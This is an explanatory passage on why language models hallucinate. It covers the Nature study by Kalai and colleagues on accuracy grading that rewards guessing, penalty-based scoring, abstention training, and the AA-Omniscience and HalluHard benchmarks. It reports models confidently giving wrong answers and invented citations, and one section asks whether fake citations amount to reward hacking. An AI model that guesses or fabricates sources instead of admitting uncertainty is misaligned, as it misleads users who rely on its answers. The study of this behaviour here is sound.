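Memory also helps less on topics where a model has stored few facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest average quality in the study by Smith and colleagues, at 0.85. It scored 0.90 for references on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32. The formula, fitted to smaller models of a different design, predicts 0.91 and 0.56.

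Each of these two scores is based on at most ten references, and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed almost no correlation between quality and frequency across all 24 topics. The rural topic may therefore be an exception for this model rather than part of a steady decline. There is stronger evidence for the wider pattern, since quality tended to be higher on more common topics in 37 of the 38 models, with a median correlation of 0.55.

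Making models larger would be an expensive way to close the gap. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and far outside the range of the models used to fit the formula, so neither is a reliable forecast. For very rare topics, Smith and colleagues recommend giving the model access to documents instead. When no documents are available, the user depends on the model to admit that it can't supply ten references, and the prompt in this experiment discouraged that admission.

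## The 2026 Nature study: how grading by accuracy rewards guessing

In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues published an explanation in *Nature* of why language models guess so often. Three of the four authors have worked at OpenAI, which released an earlier version of the paper in September 2025. They argue that training a model to predict text leads to errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no mistakes. They also argue that later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but developers compare models by accuracy, which rewards guessing. In the *k*-and-*g* model, the first argument explains why a model lacks some answers, and the second explains why its guess rate stays high.

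### Why predicting text leads to errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues consider an ideal case in which the text contains no false statements. The model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's.

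To work out how many errors this causes, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements in this task are true and appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are false, and every plausible falsehood is equally likely to appear. Any language model can do the task, because it gives each statement a probability. If there are |*E*| plausible falsehoods, the model counts as accepting a statement when its probability is above 1/|*E*|, and as rejecting it otherwise. The theorem is:

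- error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood that the model accepts adds more than 1/|*E*| to its error rate but makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the classification task. True statements that the model rejects also lead to errors, though less directly. If such statements are common in real text, a calibrated model must write rejected statements about as often as they appear there. When falsehoods far outnumber truths, most of the rejected statements it writes will be false.

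For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. The probability is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the classification task wrong. Here *δ* is zero, so the error rate must be at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Guessing at random gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

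The theorem sets a minimum error rate for well-calibrated models, and models usually are well calibrated straight after pretraining. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated because real text rarely consists of that phrase. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives another example, a program with a database of answers and a calculator that could answer a fixed set of questions, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate.

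Some errors involve a pattern that the model can't represent well. In the preprint's tests, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models read text in chunks called tokens, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how many arbitrary facts a model will get wrong after pretraining. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. If the training text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, a singer's three times, and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%.

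The singleton rate gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the training text. If one of the ten mentions were removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it would be the only mention of that birthday, so the model would never have seen that birthday. The idea comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as real text does, and almost all of its answers are wrong. With *N* training examples and at least *m* wrong answers to each question, the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%:

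- error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is an approximation for very large training sets. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of 18.9% for a billion examples, but only 7.7% for a million. They also prove that the bound can't be raised much, because a program that memorises every answer it sees and guesses at random on the rest is calibrated and has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

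Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result that left out questions and abstentions. In their example, half of all posts about what someone ate for lunch appear only once, so a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it described.

Scholarly references don't fit this explanation well. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear in several places, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be a cause. Smith and colleagues' study supports this, since larger models gave better references on the same topics.

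Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* and found that the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately made the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The theorem is therefore good evidence about pretraining, but it doesn't explain why chatbots still guess after developers have trained them further to be truthful.

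### When a guess is worth making

Because accuracy gives no credit for abstaining, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, but it will still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" every time and scores zero.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *L* points, an abstention scores zero, and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero when:

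- *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the threshold *t*. To get the highest score, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above *t* and abstain when it is below. The table applies this rule to an answer with an 80% chance of being right, under each of the four penalties in the *Nature* study.

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
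|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.00 | Abstain |

The same thresholds apply if errors score zero and abstentions score *t* points. If "I don't know" scores 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the answer has a better than 75% chance of being right.

Error penalties are an old idea. Several school and university entrance exams have used them and stated the penalty in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do the same through open rubrics, which state the penalty in the question. With a closed rubric, the treatment of errors is not given in the question. Kalai and colleagues want to add open rubrics to the main benchmarks that developers already use, because separate hallucination tests get much less attention.

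### Two small OpenAI models

In the 2026 Nature study, researchers ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show how the instructions can change a ranking. They gave the models only the question in one run and added an instruction to make a best guess in the other.

| | GPT-5-mini, question only | o4-mini, question only | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
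| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy in the first run was due to abstention, not a lack of knowledge.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. When instructed to guess, it answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but the share it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, only 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction.

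### How popular benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. The ten included MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench (fixing software bugs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know".

The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help meaningfully, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than one with invented details.

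Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but this does not replace a count of wrong answers. A model that got every question wrong would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten benchmarks, which they chose for their influence. HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, includes some that accept "I don't know". One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But the HELM leaderboard in the survey did not include such tests. The survey supports the claim that the most visible scores reward guessing, at least as of mid-2025.

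### A consistency check under four penalties

The main experiment tested whether grading affects the apparent value of a method that reduces hallucination. It used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the notes for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) The method works like this:

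1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model then sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If they don't, it says "I don't know".

The researchers first gave the models only the question, then added an instruction stating how much credit an abstention would earn. These credits were equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table shows scores without and with the check for a penalty of 0, which gives accuracy, and a penalty of 1, which gives the net score.

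| Model | Accuracy, question only | Net score, question only | Accuracy, open rubric | Net score, open rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

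With the bare question, the check lowered the accuracy of every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. But for Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers, which is accuracy minus the net score, fell from 28% to 9%. The check removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 correct ones per 100 questions.

With an open rubric, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers used a different method. Even with an open rubric, abstaining can't raise a score when errors aren't penalised, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. It could switch methods because the rubric stated how answers would be scored.

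The table also shows that a penalty favours the check even when the model isn't told about the penalty. With the bare question, the check raised all four net scores. The open rubric also lets the model adjust its own behaviour. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

A higher score after more abstention doesn't always mean better judgement. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate. It proposes comparing methods when they answer the same share of questions. By this standard, the check did well on Gemini 3 Pro. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed about 21 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, almost the reverse of what the check did.

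The gains at penalties of 3 and 9 are weaker evidence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so always saying "I don't know" would have scored higher. Even random abstention brings a negative score closer to zero. The negative scores do show that the models kept answering when their chance of being right was too low to justify an answer under the stated rule.

### What a stated penalty leaves out

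Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter. A model might abstain sensibly when a benchmark states a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, then go back to guessing when a user asks the same question without stating a penalty.

Following a stated rule is also easier than judging how much an error matters. A wrong load limit for a lift can kill someone, while a wrong expansion of an acronym usually does little harm. An open rubric states the penalty, so the model doesn't have to make that judgement. A closed test could use a different hidden penalty for each question to check whether the model is more careful about the lift, but its designers would have difficulty agreeing on how harmful each error is.

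The three grades also give no credit for partial answers. In an example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. "Some time in autumn" would have been true and fairly useful, but a grader checking for an exact date would have to mark it as wrong or as no answer. Models can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask what the user means, and a good benchmark would give credit for these.

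Epoch AI already uses an open rubric in its "guessing game" instruction for SimpleQA Verified, with *L* = 0. However, only a test with penalties above zero can show whether a model declines to answer when it should.

### Do models adjust to a stated penalty?

In the *Nature* experiment, models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. In two other tests, they made almost no adjustment to the penalty for wrong answers. One of them, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025), gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and science, with penalties from 1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if a model is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

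In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried penalties from 0.1 to 100 and asked models how confident they were. Neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed much as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference either.

The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it hadn't used. The score was still below zero, so its confidence was also too high.

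The type of question may explain much of the difference between these results. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and several recent models already abstain on many of them without being told to. The other two tests mostly used exam problems, where a model can usually work towards some answer and may not detect its mistake. The models and the wording of the rules also differed. The results suggest that stating a penalty helps somewhat on recall questions, but users can't yet rely on it to stop a model from guessing.

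### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

The proposal assumes that a model has some way to distinguish likely answers from unlikely ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny this in *Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply to the preprint. They argue that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, and rewarding it can't teach the model when it is appropriate.

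They propose an external "Licensing Oracle", which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests. Such a system can be very useful where the store is complete and reliable, but it can't confirm a true claim that is missing from the store.

Their reply is right that rewards don't supply missing facts. Kalai and colleagues agree, since the first half of their argument is about errors that arise before any benchmark is involved. But several experiments conflict with the claim that models have no usable sign that they lack a fact. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions and then allowed it to abstain. Lower confidence went with more errors (a correlation of −0.97 across groups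 of answers), and confidence was the best predictor of when the model would abstain. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA are also evidence against the claim.

A model doesn't have to be large to recognise when it can't answer a question. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply say it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

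### Does grading really shape training?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by their benchmark scores, so benchmarks that reward guessing produce models that guess. This is plausible, and developers do advertise results on several of the benchmarks in the survey. But the experiment didn't involve training models or observing developers' decisions. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the preprint that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini even though the model was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini, which is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim.

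There is much better evidence that the scoring rule used *during* training affects guessing. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to one question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a rule that gives a correct response 1 and anything else −1. "I don't know" and a false answer then get the same score, so training favours neither. If abstaining scores 0 instead, it ranks between a wrong answer and a right one.

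Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for errors. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong, and it abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the change, because only the penalty differed between these versions, apart from small changes to the settings for the one with no penalty.

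The results were less dramatic on competition mathematics with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% of the problems right, about one percentage point fewer than with no penalty. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on about a third of the problems and got 63% right.

Too large a penalty can make a model stop answering altogether. At a penalty of 20, the puzzle-solving model abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen even with a penalty of 1. Once every response to a question is an abstention, all of them earn the same reward, and the model gets no signal that it should try to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without severely hurting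 performance, especially in larger models.

Showing that rewards explain the guessing in released models is harder. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more after the training than before it.

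This is what one would expect if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be greatest on the questions where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it wasn't. The later versions may instead have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to supply citations they didn't have. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show which explanation is right.

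Open rubrics also require a single model to adjust to whatever penalty a question states, an ability that training with one fixed penalty doesn't provide. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems with varying stated penalties. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did not match the models they had trained for one penalty each.

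## AA-Omniscience: subtracting points for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main scores that developers compete on to penalise errors. In AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, models answer short factual questions from memory, and the main score subtracts points for wrong answers. The benchmark also makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, which ranks models by overall ability, so guessing can lower a model's place in that ranking too.

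### Questions written by an AI agent

The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues wanted to test knowledge that people use at work, not trivia, and the six areas account for 44% of US wages.

An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation. It then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended too much on their source. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have many answers, so the agent narrowed it to the Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation, because the answer is a fact about the documentation rather than about Python.

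The questions also had to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from many developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. They acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions may favour OpenAI's models, because the questions may resemble those models' own wording. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK.

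### The prompt, the grader and three formulas

The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because this is better than a wrong answer. This is only partly an open rubric, since the prompt ranks abstentions above errors but doesn't give the difference in score. Answering raises the net score on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that is 70% sure might follow the prompt cautiously and abstain, and so score lower on average than if it had answered.

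Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers at launch. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades matched those of human graders more often than three other models' grades did. The grading instructions are more lenient towards hedging than SimpleQA's. For example, if a model answers that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment but it could have been either of two philosophers, that counts as an abstention.

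Some examples in the grader's instructions are inconsistent. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. A height of 1.75 metres passes when the reference is 1.73, although the instructions require numbers to match to the last significant figure. These inconsistencies may affect few grades, but they make it harder to predict how numerical answers will be graded.

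With *c* correct answers, *p* partly correct ones, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the three scores are:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A partly correct answer counts the same as an abstention in all three formulas. The hallucination rate is the guess rate *g* from the *k*-and-*g* model, except that partly correct answers lower it.

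### Results in November 2025

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. All the others gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. The table shows four of the 36. The share of wrong answers and the last two net scores are calculated from the rounded accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
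|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

"High" refers to the amount of reasoning GPT-5 does before it answers. At this setting, it answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku. When the models didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 nearly always gave a wrong answer, while Haiku usually abstained or gave a partly correct one. Excluding partly correct answers, 44% of GPT-5's answers and 42% of Haiku's were right, so the two models would look almost equally reliable if judged on precision alone.

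The instruction to prefer abstention had a limited effect on most models. One model attempted 42% of the questions, and all the others attempted at least 65%.

The leading model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Someone choosing a model for one field therefore learns more from the score for that field than from the overall ranking.

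General ability was also a poor predictor of AA-Omniscience scores. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the version of the Intelligence Index used at the time but badly on AA-Omniscience because of their high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that scored below the leading models on most other tests, did comparatively well.

### Size raises accuracy but doesn't reliably reduce guessing

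Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones had higher accuracy, as expected if they store more facts, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall with size. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 also outscored other models of similar or larger size.

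The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53%, 14 percentage points above the previous record. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model could recall much more, but it was no more likely to admit when it didn't know an answer.

Three months later, Google did the reverse. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), the new model's accuracy was again about 53%, but its hallucination rate was 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 41 to 24 per 100 questions, and the net score rose from 13 to about 30. This is good evidence that a developer can substantially reduce guessing without losing accuracy. It also means that a higher net score alone doesn't show whether a model has learned more or started to abstain more.

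A model can guess wrong more often and still get a higher net score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. The additional correct answers outnumbered the additional wrong ones.

### Version 1.1 and the latest figures

The best scores rose quickly. Before the benchmark changed in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues introduced, with a net score of 44. The highest accuracy was 67%.

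Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published in 2025. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version, so comparing scores from versions 1 and 1.1 is a poor way to measure progress.

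According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. Fable 5.2 failed to give a fully correct answer to about 21% of the questions, so even the model with the highest net score gave a wrong answer in about 57% of those cases (12/21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

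Other models have the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are both at 4%, and the tiny LFM3-1.7B is at 8%. On version 1, the lowest rate was 1%, from the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B.

LFM3-1.7B's hallucination rate of 8% shows that a model needs very little knowledge to abstain often. The low rate doesn't make this tiny model more useful than Fable 5.2. At that rate, it needs an accuracy of only about 7% to get a net score above zero, and a model that can answer 7% of the questions is little help to most users.

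Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it can't have given wrong answers to more than about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2 with different reasoning settings, and the third is 64. Carbon's net score can't be higher than that, so its accuracy must be no more than about 65%, well below Fable's. But Carbon is much less likely than Fable to mislead a user when it can't answer.

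The Fable results also include some answers from other models. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request to Fable, they can send it to another Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions. The score is therefore a better measure of the answers users would get from the service than of the knowledge stored in Fable itself.

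### How the size of the penalty decides the ranking

The net score treats one wrong answer as exactly cancelling one right answer. This is a choice, and a different one can change the ranking. With a penalty of *L* points for each wrong answer, the average score per question in the *k*-and-*g* model is:

- score = *k* − *L*(1 − *k*)*g*

System A from the first section can answer 80% of the questions correctly and guesses on 90% of the rest, so its score is 0.80 − 0.18*L*. System B can answer 30% correctly and guesses on 10% of the rest, so its score is 0.30 − 0.07*L*.

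| Penalty *L* | System A | System B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.82 | −0.33 | 0 |

A scores higher at the penalty that AA-Omniscience uses, and B scores higher once *L* passes about 4.5 (0.50/0.11). But both scores are negative by then, because a system's score reaches zero when *L* equals its ratio of right to wrong answers, which is 4.4 for A and 4.3 for B. A user who minds errors enough to prefer B would therefore be better off with no answers from either system, unless there is some way to check them.

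The cautious system can win with a positive score if its answers are also more precise. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were 50%. With a hallucination rate of 4%, it would answer 2% of the questions wrongly and overtake Fable 5.2 at a penalty of about 2.9, where both models would score about 0.44. The 50% is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate change in the penalty could change the ranking of the top models.

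The published figures are enough for readers to apply a penalty of their own:

- score = accuracy − *L* × (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Someone who will check every answer might choose a penalty close to zero, while someone who will act on the answers without checking needs a higher one. The calculation assumes that the model would have given the same answers under any penalty, which is reasonable here because the prompt never states the penalty.

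Two versions of Claude Fable tie with a penalty of *L* = 1. On version 1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Fable 5, and 67.2% and 72.6% for Fable 5.1. The newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so both have a net score of about 43. With a penalty of 2, Fable 5 would lead 21.4 to 19.6. With the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a future version, Fable 5.1 would lead 55.3 to 54.4.

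The lower penalty would also have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude 4.5 Haiku at launch, with scores of about 14 and 5. The two models tie at a penalty of roughly 0.8, so a fairly small reduction in the penalty would have erased Haiku's lead.

### What each number hides

A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch because the others did so poorly. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, though no model came close to abstaining that often. The best models now score in the sixties, so a score of zero is no longer near the top.

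The net score combines the shares of right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how large each share is. System B's net score of 23 could also come from a model that answers every question and gets 61.5% right and 38.5% wrong. That model would give more than five times as many wrong answers as System B.

Guessing also affects the net score less as accuracy rises. In November 2025, GPT-5's net score would have been about 49 points higher if it had abstained on every question it answered wrongly. Fable 5.2 would gain only about 12 points. Among very knowledgeable models, the net score therefore increasingly measures knowledge, even though their hallucination rates may still differ greatly.

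The hallucination rate isolates guessing better, but it covers only the questions a model didn't get right, which differ for each model. It covered 84% of the questions for Claude 4.5 Haiku at launch, but covers only about 21% of a newer set for Fable 5.2, presumably including many of the most obscure ones. The two rates therefore don't show how Fable would behave if it didn't know the answers to the questions Haiku failed. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that both models failed.

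This also means that learning a fact can raise a model's hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and abstains or is partly correct on the other 9. If it learned the answer to one of those 9, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12/21) to 60% (12/20). The same effect explains part of the rise from 63.6% for Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's greater accuracy alone would have raised the rate to about 67%, and additional wrong answers account for the rest.

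A model's Intelligence Index score can fall slightly when the model learns more, because the Index uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Accuracy makes up 10% of the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. On this formula, Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 of the 15 available points (7.90 for accuracy and 2.14 for not hallucinating), but it would earn 10.00 after learning one more answer. A model that always abstained would earn 5 points, while the figures for GPT-5 from November 2025 would earn 4.85. The net score also puts GPT-5 below a model that always abstains, at about −10 against zero, but an additional right answer always raises the net score.

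All three numbers also depend on the choice of questions. Like SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience uses questions selected to be hard for current models, so accuracy understates how well a model would do on everyday ones. Harder questions also lower the net score, even if the model is no more likely to guess. For example, a model with a guess rate of 90% scores 62 on a set where it knows 80% of the answers and −14 on a set where it knows 40%.

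Removing a question that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy and usually the net score, but doesn't change the hallucination rate, which is calculated without counting correct answers. However, version 1.1 also introduced new questions, corrections and a new grader, so its hallucination rates aren't safely comparable with the old ones either.

### Public and private questions

To limit leakage, Artificial Analysis released only 600 of the 6,000 questions in 2025 and kept the rest private. Jackson and colleagues chose the 600 so that models' results on them would closely match those on the full set. The close match they reported is therefore partly due to how they selected the questions, and is weak evidence about leakage.

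When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which has a new public set, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. Memorised answers would have raised the public scores, so the comparison gives no sign of widespread leakage.

But the models had little opportunity to memorise the answers, because Artificial Analysis had removed all the previously published questions and the public ones in version 1.1 had only just appeared. The close match mainly shows that the public and private questions are about equally hard, which will make the comparison more useful later. If a model released in 2027 scores ten points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, leakage will be a likely explanation.

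Testers would need to look at each model separately, because an average over 86 models can hide one that trained on the answers. A gain of 20 points for a single model would move the average difference by less than a quarter of a point. Keeping questions private doesn't remove the risk entirely either. Private questions are unpublished, but to test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send them through a service that the developer or a partner runs.

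## HalluHard: follow-up questions, citations and web search

Most of the tests described so far use single questions and don't let the model search. But many people ask chatbots follow-up questions, and the chatbot can look things up and cite what it finds. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, and checks whether the cited sources support the models' claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, at about 30%.

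### Three answers and a grader that opens the source

The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A test runs like this:

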